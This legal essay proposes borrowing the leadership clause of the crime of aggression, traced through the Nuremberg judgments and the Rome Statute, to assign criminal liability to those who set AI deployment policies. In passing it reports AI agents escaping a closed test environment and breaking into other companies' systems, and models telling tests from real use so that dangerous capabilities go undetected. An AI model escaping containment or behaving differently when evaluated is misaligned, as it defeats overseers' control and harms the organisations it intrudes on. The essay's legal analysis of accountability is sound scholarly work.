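# Leadership liability for aggression as a model for the criminal responsibility of those who set AI developers' deployment policies

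## The proposal and the legal ideas it rests on

A person commits the crime of aggression by planning, preparing, initiating or executing a state's unlawful use of armed force. Only people with a certain power over the state's policy can commit it, so it covers the head of government who decides on an invasion but not the conscript who takes part. Lawyers call this restriction the leadership clause.

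The question is whether the same restriction could guide criminal law when an AI system causes serious harm. An AI developer decides whether to put a system to use, for whom, with what safeguards and under what monitoring. These decisions form its deployment policy, and the people who make or decisively shape them are its policy-setters. Under the proposed model, a prosecutor would start with the policy-setters rather than with the nurse, driver or clerk who was running the system when it went wrong. The model uses the structure of the crime of aggression as a pattern for an ordinary national offence, without treating the release of a faulty product as an act of war.

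The model consists of three claims, and each can stand or fall without the others:

1. Guilt attaches to a policy. The wrong lies in a decision that governs thousands of uses of a system, even if only one of those uses hurts somebody.
2. Guilt falls on those with power over the policy. In the law of aggression they make up the policy level, the group with enough power over a decision to meet the leadership clause.
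3. People who only carry the policy out are not guilty of this offence. This is the follower exclusion, and it gives no general immunity. A soldier who shoots prisoners during an aggressive war is guilty of a war crime, though not of aggression.

### Aggression and the courts that try it

Courts have rarely tried the crime of aggression. The first to do so was the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, where the Allied powers tried the leading figures of Nazi Germany in 1945 and 1946. The charge was then called crimes against peace. American military tribunals later tried others in the same city, including German generals and the directors of the chemical company IG Farben. Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression* explains that the first tribunal's charter contained no rule about rank. The judges supplied one, and in the American trials it became a requirement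 that the accused could "shape or influence" the policy of war.

The International Criminal Court in The Hague is a permanent court that can try genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. It has had jurisdiction over aggression only since 17 July 2018, according to ICC Forum, and Chatham House reports no aggression prosecutions there and expects few. The Statute's leadership clause is narrower than the standard the American tribunals applied. As quoted in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Reviewing the Crime of Aggression*, it requires the accused to be in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. Any proposal that borrows from this law therefore relies on a few judgments from the 1940s and on treaty provisions on aggression that the Court has yet to apply.

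### Guilty acts and guilty minds

A conviction usually requires a guilty act, or *actus reus*, which is something the accused did, or failed to do despite a duty to do it. It also requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, the state of mind that makes the act blameworthy.

States of mind come in degrees. Suppose a haulage manager sends out a lorry with worn brakes and it kills a cyclist. A manager who wanted the cyclist dead acted with intention. One who did not want this but was practically certain that somebody would die acted with knowledge. One who saw a serious and unjustified risk of a crash and sent the lorry out anyway was reckless. One who never thought about the brakes, when any careful manager would have, was negligent.

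The lowest mental state on this scale that is enough for guilt depends on the offence. The Rome Statute's default is "intent and knowledge", and Coco (2026) points out in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that recklessness is not enough unless the law on the particular crime allows it. National law often requires less. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, recounts the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller, who admitted that she lacked the strength to control the dogs, had kept walking them unmuzzled. California's Supreme Court held that the murder charge required only awareness of endangering another person's life. Under the rule of wilful blindness, a person who deliberately avoids learning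 the facts may also count in law as knowing them.

The person who commits an offence is its principal. An accomplice helps or encourages the principal and shares the guilt, but prosecutors usually have to prove more about the accomplice's state of mind. Under United States law, according to Just Security, someone who aids a crime must act with the purpose that it succeed, and knowing about it is not enough. In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx over parcels it had carried for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings. They dropped the case four days into the trial without giving a reason, but the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

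Accomplice liability fits AI harm badly for two reasons. The first concerns state of mind, since a developer that sells a system for lawful work does not want it to fail. The second is that when the system malfunctions, there may be no guilty principal for anyone to have helped. The law of aggression addresses the second problem by treating the leader as the principal, guilty of planning or launching the aggression. The prosecution need not prove that any soldier committed a crime, but it must prove that the state as a whole acted unlawfully. State of mind is no easier to prove for aggression, since the leader must know what sort of war it is.

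### Companies and their officers

A company is a legal person, and many legal systems can convict one, but they differ on whose conduct counts as the company's. In the United States, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit (Slabe 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). In England, the person who acted must be a senior manager acting within their authority. Courts can fine a convicted company, or put it on probation and order reforms, but they cannot imprison it. Convicting the company also does not convict its officers. To convict an officer, the prosecution ordinarily has to prove that officer's own part in the crime and own state of mind, though a few special rules require less.

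A criminal case can depend on what executives knew even when the defendant is the company. In Indiana, prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. According to Just Security, the prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first. The jury acquitted the company.

The Nuremberg courts could try only individuals, although Gauld (2025) notes in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* that their decisions also dealt with corporate liability. The International Criminal Court also tries only individuals. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce (2025) considers this a shortcoming of the Court as a template for enforcing AI rules, because such rules would mostly bind companies. The limit matters less for a model aimed at the people who set policy, and may even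 help, because a prosecutor who can charge only individuals has to identify which ones to charge.

### From developer to operator

Three parties are usually involved between the decision to release an AI system and the harm to a victim. The developer builds the system, a deploying company such as a hospital or a bank uses it in its own work, and the operator runs or supervises it when it acts.

Each party involved in deploying an AI system leaves the next one less to decide. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how the developer determines what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) can do, sets the safeguards and writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that apply to every request. The user's own instructions take effect within those limits. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) finds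 the same pattern in Lavender and Gospel, systems that recommend targets to the Israeli military. It argues that software which filters targets in advance moves real discretion from the commander to the people who set its thresholds and chose its training data. The officer who confirms a target is often short of time and prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendation too readily, and both problems also occur outside the military.

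All three roles can also fall within one company. Slabe recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI was internally evaluating models with reduced safeguards when AI agents running on them escaped their closed test environment. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of at least one other company. This happened without any sale to a customer, so a deployment policy has to cover use inside the developer as well as release to the public. Slabe's proposed offence defines deployment the same way.

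In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo treats the case as emblematic of a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible rather than the programmers or developers. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further, arguing that liability may fall on the nearest human being, whatever control that person had. Tempe is weak support for this stronger claim, because the driver had a real job to do and was not doing it. It does show that the driver fitted an existing offence much more easily than whoever had decided to put the car on a public road. Under the aggression model, the driver could still have been charged for the inattention, but whoever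 made that decision could have been charged too.

Programmers, engineers, companies and political leaders may all contribute to how a system works, and Coco notes that this "problem of many hands" makes it hard to identify one responsible person higher up.

### Earlier work

The published work that comes closest to the whole argument is a 2025 article by Christine Carpenter on adapting the crime of aggression to AI. Coco cites it for the view that humans remain responsible for violations committed through an AI system. Coco also reports that Carpenter argues for strict liability (liability without a guilty mind) where an AI-enabled attack is "ultrahazardous". Whether an attack is ultrahazardous depends on the size of the risk, whether reasonable care could remove it, and how uncommon the activity is. Neither point relies on the leadership clause or on a developer's decision to release a product.

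The argument for release decisions has to come from separate literatures, whose writers accept some of the model's claims and reject others. Scharf and Bazzy come closest to the model on power. They would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" and apply command responsibility, the rule that makes superiors guilty when they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But they count developers, procurement officers and operators all as commanders. They therefore accept the model's second claim, that liability follows influence, but not its third, because they extend liability all the way down the chain and give the operator no exemption.

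Krook and Slabe accept that fault can lie in how a company runs its affairs, but they would charge the company itself. Under Slabe's proposed offence, a company would be guilty if it developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold, unless it proved that it took reasonable precautions. Krook draws on the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", which lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its policies and practices. Krook argues that often no single person intends or foresees the harm. It results from inadequate testing, poor data or missing safeguards across a development process to which thousands of people may have contributed.

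If that is the usual case, the aggression model has a serious problem, because only individuals can be convicted under it and there may be no individual who knew enough. The best reply is that somebody still has to approve a release, and a court can examine what that person knew at the time. Krook partly concedes this, accepting that some decisions trace back to a chief executive or a chief risk officer. How many do is a factual question about how AI companies work internally, which a legal analogy can't settle.

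Pearce also draws on the International Criminal Court, but uses its institutional arrangements, such as those for state cooperation, and the lessons of its political history, not the definition of aggression.

### A fictional case

The case below is fictional. It serves as a common test for each element of the model.

A developer releases an AI agent that writes medication orders for a hospital. In tests before release, 4 in every 1,000 orders contained a dangerous dose. The hospital puts 10,000 orders a day through the agent, so at that rate 40 a day are dangerous. Pharmacists catch 38 of them, and the other 2 reach patients, or 1 in every 5,000 orders. By the end of the second week, 28 dangerous orders have reached patients, and in the third week a patient dies from another.

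These calculations assume that the agent errs as often in use as it did in tests, which is true in the fictional case. Real developers have less assurance of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected before release.

Seven people had some part in what happened. Five of them worked for the developer or put money into it:

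- The chief executive approved the release.
- A board member saw a one-page summary that did not include the error rate.
- The head of safety advised a delay of eight weeks and then signed the release record.
- An engineer, on instruction, switched off the warnings for borderline doses.
- An investor had offered funding that depended on the release date.

The other two worked at the hospital, which is the deploying company:

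- A manager bought the system and set the staffing levels.
- A pharmacist, the operator in this case, approved the fatal order.

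## How the Nuremberg trials separated policy-makers from followers

The seven people in the hospital case stand at different distances from the decision to release the agent. Judges in occupied Germany had to sort a similar spread of defendants after the Second World War. Between 1946 and 1949 they tried ministers, admirals, bankers, diplomats and factory directors for crimes against peace, and they acquitted most of them of that charge. The United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003) goes through the verdicts defendant by defendant. The outcomes were as follows:

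| Trial | Decided | Tried for crimes against peace | Convictions that stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Military Tribunal | 1946 | 22 | 12 |
| Krupp | 1948 | 12 | 0 |
| IG Farben | 1948 | 23 | 0 |
| High Command | 1948 | 13 | 0 |
| Roechling (French zone) | 1948, appeal 1949 | Hermann Roechling and colleagues | 0 |
| Ministries | 1949 | 14 | 3 |

### The first tribunal

*The crime of aggression and public international law* (Wong, 2016) describes how the judges of the International Military Tribunal first established that Germany had waged wars of aggression and only then examined what each defendant had done. The finding about Germany applied to every defendant, and the later American tribunals had to accept it.

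Count one of the indictment alleged a common plan or conspiracy to wage aggressive war, and count two alleged planning, preparing, initiating or waging it. All 22 defendants faced count one, and 16 of them also faced count two. The judges convicted eight on both counts and four more on count two but not count one.

The verdicts depended heavily on what each defendant had known about Hitler's plans. Hitler had disclosed them at four secret meetings, and attending one was strong evidence of knowledge. The judges also convicted Rudolf Hess, who had attended none of the meetings, because he was so close to Hitler that he must have known. A high post was not enough to prove knowledge. Martin Bormann held senior party offices while Hitler was forming the plans, but the judges acquitted him on count one because he had not been at the meetings.

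Walther Funk ran the economics ministry from 1938 and the central bank from 1939. The judges accepted that he was not a leading figure in originating the plans for war and that he worked under Hermann Göring's supervision. They still convicted him on count two for helping to prepare the attacks on Poland and the Soviet Union, so a person could be guilty of preparing a war that someone else had conceived. Funk had drawn up plans for financing the war, quietly turned Germany's foreign exchange into gold, and helped plan the printing of roubles for use in occupied Soviet territory.

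Hjalmar Schacht had held the same two posts before Funk, and the judges called him a central figure in rearmament. He had raised the loans that paid for it and organised industry for war. But the judges held that "rearmament of itself is not criminal" unless it is part of a plan for aggressive war. Schacht said he had wanted a Germany strong enough to command respect. From 1936 he had argued on financial grounds for limiting rearmament, and he lost first his influence and then his posts. The judges thought him unusually well placed to see what the spending was for, but they acquitted him because they were not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that he had known of the plans for aggressive war.

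Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines and, from 1943, its whole navy. The judges cleared him of preparing or initiating war because he had then been a line officer with tactical duties and had not been present when Hitler announced his plans. They convicted him of waging war because his submarines did most of the damage to Allied and neutral shipping, he alone ran that campaign, and from 1943 he conferred with Hitler about 120 times.

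Albert Speer, a confidant of Hitler since 1934, became armaments minister in 1942, after all the wars had begun. The judges acquitted him on both aggression counts. They reasoned that arms production helped the war effort in the same way as any other productive enterprise, and that this did not amount to waging war.

Dönitz was convicted of waging aggressive war and Speer was acquitted of it because Dönitz directed fighting, while Speer supplied it. Their power doesn't explain the different verdicts, since both had influence with Hitler and ran something essential to the war. Speer's acquittal on this charge is a problem for an analogy with AI, because a developer also supplies something that other people use. The model avoids this problem only if the wrong lies in the deployment policy and not in supplying a useful product.

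### The industrialists

In December 1945 the Allied Control Council for Germany adopted Control Council Law No. 10, which gave the later trials a common legal basis. The law listed several ways a person could count as having committed a crime, such as being a principal or an accessory. The last, which applied only to crimes against peace, covered anyone who held a high political, civil or military position in Germany or one of its allies, or a "high position in the financial, industrial or economic life" of any of those countries.

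This clause is one of a series of alternatives joined by "or", so on a literal reading high office alone would be enough for guilt. Despite this wording, the United Nations review reads the clause as a limit on who can be guilty. Prosecutors in the High Command case did not press the literal reading, and the judges there treated a defendant's position only as evidence. On either reading, the drafters plainly thought that some bankers and industrialists might be guilty.

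In the Krupp case, the first to be decided, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal acquitted all twelve officials of the steel and arms firm of the charge of aggression after the prosecution had presented its evidence, finding that there was not even a case to answer. The judges required proof that a defendant had actually known of the plans for at least one of the wars. They also reasoned that if Speer, who was in charge of all German arms production, had not waged aggressive war, the managers of one firm could hardly have done so. They added that they were not ruling out the guilt of "industrialists, as such", and that only the evidence against these twelve had failed.

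A few weeks later, the IG Farben judges had to decide whether the 23 directors and officials on trial had known they were arming Germany for aggressive war. Prosecutors argued that the defendants must have known from the scale of rearmament. The judges answered that this inference might hold against military experts who knew the full extent of the programme. But the defendants were chemical industrialists, and no evidence showed that they knew how far general rearmament had gone or how strong neighbouring armies were. Without knowing the strength of those armies, nobody can tell whether an arsenal exceeds the needs of defence. Hitler had also promised peace in his public speeches. The judges tried to assess what the defendants knew at the time, not what was obvious after the war.

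The judges closely examined the four most senior men. All four had contributed to rearmament, but the evidence fell far short of proving that they knew of plans for aggressive war. The case against the other 19 defendants was even weaker.

The remaining charge was waging war after it had begun, when anyone could see that Germany was fighting. On this charge, the judges relied on the defendants' position as well as their knowledge. They wrote that the defendants had taken part as followers and not as leaders, and that a standard low enough to include them would set no obvious limit on who else could be held liable.

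One member of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Judge Hebert, agreed to the acquittals with evident discomfort. He thought the factual questions were close and attributed the result to precedent (Schacht, Speer, Krupp and the acquitted Roechling officials) and to a very generous use of reasonable doubt. Other judges might have convicted by drawing inferences as they would in an ordinary criminal trial. Some of the defendants had also ordered company records destroyed, which probably deprived the prosecution of essential evidence.

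In the same opinion for the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Hebert concluded that the directors had taken part in a gigantic armament programme "with reckless disregard of the consequences". He could not convict them because prosecutors had not proved that they had exact knowledge of a decision to wage aggressive war, but he wanted international law broadened to cover such recklessness. This may be the most important passage in all the judgments for the proposed model, because a company that releases a faulty product is much more likely to have been reckless than to have known that a particular disaster was coming. If an AI offence copied the knowledge requirement of the 1940s along with the leadership clause, many of the people it was meant for would be acquitted.

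Hermann Roechling, who headed a steel firm, was the only industrialist ever found guilty of crimes against peace. A tribunal in the French zone convicted him, and an appeal court overturned the conviction in 1949. The appeal judges considered whether he had been one of the principal originators of the war, what he had intended, and whether he had played a leading part. His case shows that judges could disagree about a businessman's liability even when they read the same law and the same 1946 precedents. Heller (2007) argues in *Retreat from Nuremberg* that the tribunals assumed private industrialists could commit the crime, which matters for the stricter control-or-direct standard adopted later.

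### The High Command test

The fullest statement of the leadership clause comes from the trial of senior German officers, among them field marshals. Fourteen faced charges and one killed himself during the trial. Harvard Law School's *NMT Case 12* records 233 sittings over ten months and a transcript of 10,316 pages. The judges set out what prosecutors had to prove against each man:

1. The accused actually knew that an aggressive war was intended and that, if launched, it would be aggressive.
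2. Having learned this, the accused was in a position to shape or influence the policy that started the war or kept it going.
3. The accused then used that position to further the policy. Someone who hindered it as far as possible lacked the criminal intent.

An officer who discovers the truth after others have settled the policy becomes liable from then on, but only if the officer is at the policy level. The crime can also begin after the war has started, because a government at war still has to decide whether to extend the war, continue it or stop.

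At the second step, the judges considered a person's actual power rather than their rank. A general whom nobody consulted would not meet the test, but high rank did not protect a general who had real power. An adviser without a title could also meet it.

The judgment is not entirely clear on the third step. In one passage, guilt depends on furthering the policy. In another, a person at the policy level who learns the truth is guilty if he could have influenced the policy "and failed to do so". The two passages lead to different results for someone who knows, has influence and stays silent. The judges never had to choose between them, because they found that none of the thirteen remaining defendants had been at the policy level.

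The judges reached that finding in a single sentence, without reviewing the defendants' posts. They said the boundary lay somewhere between the dictator and the common soldier, and declined to fix it more exactly. Later courts therefore had a clear formula but no worked example of anyone who met it.

A court applying the same steps to the hospital case would sort the people involved differently from an organisation chart. The board member ranked high, but the summary left out the error rate, so the court would have to stop at the first step unless it found other evidence of knowledge. The engineer who switched off the warnings may have understood the danger better, but acted on instruction and had no evident influence over the release. The head of safety is harder to place, because they advised a delay but later helped the release go ahead by signing the record.

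### Five convictions or three

Accounts of the Ministries case give different numbers of convictions for crimes against peace because the tribunal revised its judgment. Prosecutors brought the charge against 17 senior officials, and the judges dismissed it against three before judgment. In April 1949 the judges convicted five of the remaining 14 and acquitted nine. The five convicted officials all filed memoranda alleging errors, and in December 1949 the tribunal set aside two of the convictions and confirmed the other three.

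The three whose convictions for aggression stood were Wilhelm Keppler, a state secretary in the Foreign Office; Hans Lammers, who ran Hitler's chancellery; and Paul Koerner, Göring's deputy for the economic plan that prepared Germany for war. Two diplomats, Ernst von Weizsäcker and Ernst Woermann, had theirs reversed. Both reversals divided the three judges, and one judge declined to join the order on this count (*United States v Weizsaecker*, 1949). In the separate opinion on Woermann, Judge Christianson wrote that the evidence still proved guilt over Poland beyond reasonable doubt.

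Weizsäcker's case is especially instructive because he knew of Hitler's plans and held the second-highest post in the Foreign Office, where every division reported to him. The judges acquitted him over the attack on Poland in their original judgment. They found that he generally carried out policy rather than originating it, and that he could object but could not overrule. They also concluded that he had done all he could to stop the war. He had warned foreign governments, urged Britain to hurry its planned pact with Russia, and pressed the Italians to intervene.

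The tribunal first convicted him over the seizure of Bohemia and Moravia because he had conducted diplomatic negotiations with full knowledge of what was happening. It held that silent disapproval is no defence to action. When it reversed the verdict, it kept that principle and the finding that he knew, but it took a different view of his conduct. It now found that he had neither advised nor planned the invasion, and that his statements had not lulled the Czechs, the British or the French into a false sense of security. Had he tried to deceive them, a guilty verdict would have been "imperative". The judges had also learned that his unhelpful manner in the witness box, which had damaged his credibility, came from bad advice by his lawyers.

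The Ministries judges described liability more broadly than the High Command judges. They would punish both those who plan and wage aggressive war and those who "knowingly, consciously and responsibly participate" in it, and they did not expressly mention a policy level. They also rejected the officials' claims of duress. They reasoned that an official who had openly and constantly objected would soon have lost his post, and that each of these men had instead said as little as he could. But everyone they judged held high office, so they did not have to decide whether a knowing participant far down the hierarchy would be guilty.

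### Whether the 1946 judges drew the line

The later tribunals presented themselves as following the first one. The IG Farben judges wrote that the International Military Tribunal had already drawn the line for liability between the 12 people it convicted and those who had neither planned the war nor guided the nation in it. In *Is Aggression a Leadership Crime?*, Lemos argues instead that neither the charter nor the 1946 judgment limits the crime to leaders, and that the American tribunals introduced this requirement.

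The text of the charter and the judgment supports Lemos. The charter's article on crimes makes accomplices in a common plan responsible for anything anyone does to carry it out, and another article removes superior orders as a defence. The judges wrote in the judgment that Hitler could not have made war alone and had needed statesmen, soldiers, diplomats and businessmen. They held that those who cooperated while knowing his aims became parties to his plan, and that the relation of leader and follower was no more a bar to responsibility here than in domestic organised crime. Lemos reads this as an express rejection of any leadership clause. The judgment also carries unusual legal weight because the United Nations General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the charter and the judgment in December 1946.

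Lemos's examples of convicted followers are less persuasive. The judges described Dönitz as a line officer with strictly tactical duties when explaining why he was not guilty of preparing the war. When they convicted him of waging it, they stressed that he was "no mere army or division commander". Lemos, following the scholar Carrie McDougall, presents Alfred Rosenberg as a middling party functionary, but the judges found that he was one of the originators of the plan to attack Norway and had influenced Hitler's decision. Admiral Erich Raeder, who supposedly only carried out directives, had himself thought of invading Norway. Even Funk, the best of the examples, was a minister.

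Two statements from outside the judgment, however, suggest that only leaders could be guilty. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, said in his opening statement in November 1945 that the United States wanted to reach the planners and leaders, who had used lesser people as tools. That explains whom the prosecutors chose to charge, but it doesn't establish that a lesser person could not have been guilty. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts statements of international law, went further in its 1950 commentary on the Nuremberg principles, saying that it understood "waging" aggressive war to refer only to high-ranking military personnel and high state officials. Lemos replies that the Commission cited the judgment for other comments but not for this one. The Commission also noted in the same commentary that the tribunal seemed to have applied the general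 rules on complicity.

The first tribunal's verdicts cannot settle whether only leaders could commit aggression, because it tried only major war criminals. Lemos is probably right that the leadership clause became a separate rule of law in 1948, and that the 1946 judges judged defendants by their knowledge and participation. National courts still disagree about whether the crime is limited to leaders. Ukraine's criminal code sets no limit of rank for aggression, and its courts convicted two low-level Russian defendants in 2016. In February 2024, however, its Supreme Court held that only people who play a decisive role in the policy, or who direct the military operations, can commit the crime.

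If no text obliged the judges to excuse followers, then the case for copying the rule has to rest on their reasons for it.

### The five reasons

The High Command, IG Farben and Ministries judgments contain five arguments for confining guilt to the policy level:

1. *The policy is what makes the war criminal.* Soldiers plan, march and fight in a lawful war of defence just as they do in an unlawful war of aggression. According to the High Command judges, only the purpose behind the war separates the two, and people at the policy level set that purpose.

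2. *Followers lack knowledge.* The IG Farben judges found that ordinary Germans, industrialists included, did not know of Hitler's plans. The Ministries judges added that suspicion is not enough, and that nobody can expect a citizen to investigate whether the country's cause is just.

3. *Followers lack power.* Below the policy level, the High Command judges wrote, a soldier or officer is the policy-makers' instrument and is subject to rigid military discipline. They refused to punish such people for the crimes of others.

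4. *Below the leaders there is no rational place to stop.* Most Germans supported the war in some degree. The IG Farben judges feared that a lower standard would take in the private soldier, the farmer who grew more food and the housewife who saved fat for munitions, and would end in mass punishment.

5. *A citizen cannot be made to judge the state's cause.* Someone who wrongly thinks the war lawful would risk being a criminal, and someone who wrongly thinks it unlawful would risk being a traitor. The IG Farben judges pointed out that statesmen and scholars had themselves failed to agree on what aggression was.

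The High Command judges also relied on their finding that international law had not, "at the present stage of development", made criminals of people below the policy level. That was a reason not to convict such people in 1948, but it gives no guidance to a legislature drafting a new offence.

Reason 1 explains why followers are exempt from liability for aggression but not for crimes against prisoners. The Ministries judges contrasted aggression with the murder or enslavement of prisoners, which is criminal whatever the war is for. A soldier can see the wrong in killing a prisoner but may see nothing that distinguishes crossing a border from a lawful operation.

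Reasons 2 and 5 protect only people who do not know the truth or cannot be sure of it. They would protect an ignorant minister as well as an ignorant private, but not a follower who has read the secret plans. They therefore support a strict knowledge requirement more than they support a leadership clause.

Reason 4, the fear of mass punishment, is also weaker if prosecutors have to prove knowledge, since few farmers or housewives had any. The IG Farben judges conceded that the difficulty of drawing a line should not deter a court if justice required one. Their argument is strongest when almost the whole population has contributed to the wrong, as in wartime Germany.

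A follower who knew everything therefore has to rely mainly on reasons 1 and 3, that the wrong lay in a policy made by others and that the follower could not change it. The High Command judges based reason 3 partly on military discipline, which they called "peculiar to military organization". A civilian who can refuse a task or resign has a weaker claim to be a mere instrument than a soldier who cannot.

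## The Rome Statute's stricter test and whether business leaders can meet it

The Nuremberg judges decided case by case who counted as a maker of war policy. The governments that negotiated the Rome Statute wrote a test into Article 8 bis(1), using stricter words than the American judges had used. An AI executive resembles a factory director more than a field marshal, so the proposed model must address whether those stricter words still cover business leaders, which scholars dispute.

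### The text

The definition of the crime is a single sentence, which Chlevickaitė, Busol and colleagues (2025), in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine*, reproduce in full. Almost every phrase adds a condition:

- *"Planning, preparation, initiation or execution."* These are the four kinds of conduct, and any one is enough. "Execution" alone would cover every soldier in the invading army if the sentence did not go on to limit who can commit the crime.
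- *"By a person in a position."* The accused must hold a certain power. An official footnote to the definition adds that more than one person may hold it, so a court need not look for a single ruler.
- *"Effectively."* The power has to be real. A ceremonial president who signs whatever the generals send over would probably fail the test, and a party boss without any office might pass it.
- *"To exercise control over or to direct."* Either will do. Directing means giving orders that others follow. "Control" is the word in dispute. The International Law Commission, writing about wrongful acts by states, took it to mean domination and not just oversight or influence.
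- *"The political or military action of a State."* The accused must have power over what the state does in general, and not necessarily over the attack in question. The power must still have some link to military force, so a minister who controls only cultural policy falls outside.
- *"Of an act of aggression."* A state must have used armed force against another state, in manifest violation of the UN Charter.

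The definition of aggression covers people who plan or launch the attack themselves. Article 25(3) of the Statute sets out the other ways of taking part in a crime, from committing it jointly or through another person to ordering, encouraging or assisting it. For most crimes, an accomplice needs no special status, so anyone who lends a murderer a gun can be guilty. If the same were true of aggression, an arms dealer with no power over the state could be guilty of helping a president who had that power. Article 25(3 bis) prevents this by applying the leadership clause to every form of participation, so people who only help can be guilty only if they too can control or direct the state's action.

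This raises the question of whether aggression can have accomplices at all. In *The Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability*, Nerlich starts from the International Criminal Court's case law, under which anyone with enough control over a crime to frustrate it is a principal. People who control a state could presumably have stopped its attack, which would make them all principals. Kai Ambos therefore described the practical effect of Article 25(3 bis) as "virtually nil".

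Nerlich, a legal adviser at the Court who was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that result unreasonable, because the negotiators deliberately included the whole list of ways to take part and this reading would make most of it redundant. Distinguishing control over the state from control over the particular attack avoids the problem. A minister who has real power over questions of war and peace, but only an indirect part in planning one invasion, meets the leadership clause and may still be an accomplice.

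### How "influence" became "control"

In 1996 the International Law Commission put a leadership requirement into a draft code of international crimes. It followed Nuremberg and accepted that leaders in government and the private sector could be guilty if they played a decisive part. In February 1997 the German delegation to the Rome Statute negotiations proposed replacing "shape or influence" with the stricter "control or direct", which it thought better suited to how modern states work, according to Just Security.

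Nerlich reports that some negotiators feared the old formula was too wide for democracies, where a very large circle of people could be said to shape or influence what the state does. Members of parliament, newspaper editors and party donors all do so, and every voter does in a small way. The American judges had not needed to consider this because they were trying people who had served a dictatorship.

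The word "control" also appears in the Nuremberg tradition. The prosecutor Robert Jackson said that nobody at the conference that drafted the tribunal's charter had imagined charging anyone with waging war except "topmost leaders who had some degree of control over its precipitation and policy". But the drafters did not write that limit into the charter.

The states that adopted the Statute in 1998 included aggression among the Court's crimes but left its definition to a later conference because they could not agree on one. A working group kept the German wording through its drafts, and a review conference in Kampala, Uganda, adopted it in 2010. The Court's jurisdiction over the crime began in 2018. Some delegates criticised how few people the clause would cover, but according to Just Security none disputed that aggression is a crime of leaders.

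### The dispute about industrialists

Heller attacked the new wording in 2007, while it was still a draft. In a summary on Opinio Juris, *New Essay on the Crime of Aggression* (2007), Heller names two groups who could have committed the crime under the post-war judgments but could never meet the new test: private economic actors, such as industrialists, and political or military officials who are complicit in another state's aggression. If Heller is right, the drafters were retreating from Nuremberg when they believed they were codifying it.

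The history partly supports Heller. The post-war tribunals assumed that industrialists could be guilty of aggression, but they repeatedly acquitted them, so the cases don't show how much influence would have been enough for a conviction. The Rome Statute's stricter test therefore removed a way to convict industrialists that prosecutors had never used successfully.

The weaker step is the claim that industrialists could *never* control or direct a state's action. If a weak government depended on an arms magnate, the magnate might run its military policy without holding public office. The working group's 2009 report records a similar view, that the wording was broad enough to cover people with effective control but no formal place in government, "such as industrialists". This passage gives industrialists' accusers only limited support. The delegates generally agreed that the leadership clause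 should apply to accomplices, but the report presents the remark about industrialists only as a view that someone expressed. The remark also concerns industrialists who already have effective control, so it doesn't settle whether making something an army needs amounts to control.

Carrie McDougall, who has written a book on aggression under the Rome Statute, argues that the Statute's leadership clause does not cover industrialists as such. A typical industrialist may produce the weapons for a war, but does not in that role set the state's political or military machinery in motion. She treats clerics the same way. A preacher who calls for a holy war is outside the clause, but Iran's religious leader Ayatollah Khomeini would have been inside it because he also held political power. On this argument, a factory owner can commit aggression only through another role that gives them a decisive say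 over the government or the armed forces.

The legal scholar Hajdin rejects that conclusion, arguing that "control" requires more than influence but less than absolute domination. At a minimum, a person must make an indispensable, or "but for", contribution to forming the state's policy on the use of force, meaning that there would have been no such policy without it. This test does not depend on whether the person is a principal or an accomplice, because an accomplice's help can be just as necessary as a principal's act. Private people can therefore meet the leadership clause and be guilty of aiding aggression. Hajdin gives the example of a bomber pilot, who controls the bombing but not the policy, and an industrialist, who may be in a position to influence the policy decisively without taking any part in the bombing.

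Nerlich also reads "control" broadly, but for a different reason. If control had to be complete, only dictators could commit aggression. Arguably none of the Nuremberg defendants had complete control over Germany's wars, and no politician has it in a state with a separation of powers. Nerlich therefore counts partial control as effective, as long as the person has the power to shape political and military decisions.

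Nerlich is surely right that control can be partial, and the official footnote allowing for several leaders confirms it. But it does not follow that a power to *shape* decisions is enough. The negotiators dropped "shape or influence" because they thought it too wide, and a court that read the same idea into "control" would undo their choice. A prime minister and a cabinet who need each other's agreement each have partial control, while a respected general whose memoranda ministers sometimes follow has only influence. Nerlich's argument would also do little to help prosecute industrialists, since it adds only officials who are somewhat removed from the decision but still high in the state's hierarchy.

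McDougall's reading fits the Statute's wording best. It is consistent with the decision to leave influence out of the test, and it doesn't exempt business people, because it depends on the power they actually held. Hajdin's is the only reading under which supplying a war might be enough by itself, so the test of indispensability needs a closer look.

### Suppliers nobody could replace

Suppose a government can invade its neighbour only with an AI system that plans supply routes hour by hour, and only one company makes a system good enough. The company sells it on ordinary commercial terms. Its executives have worked out what the government wants it for, but nobody at the company discusses the war with any minister.

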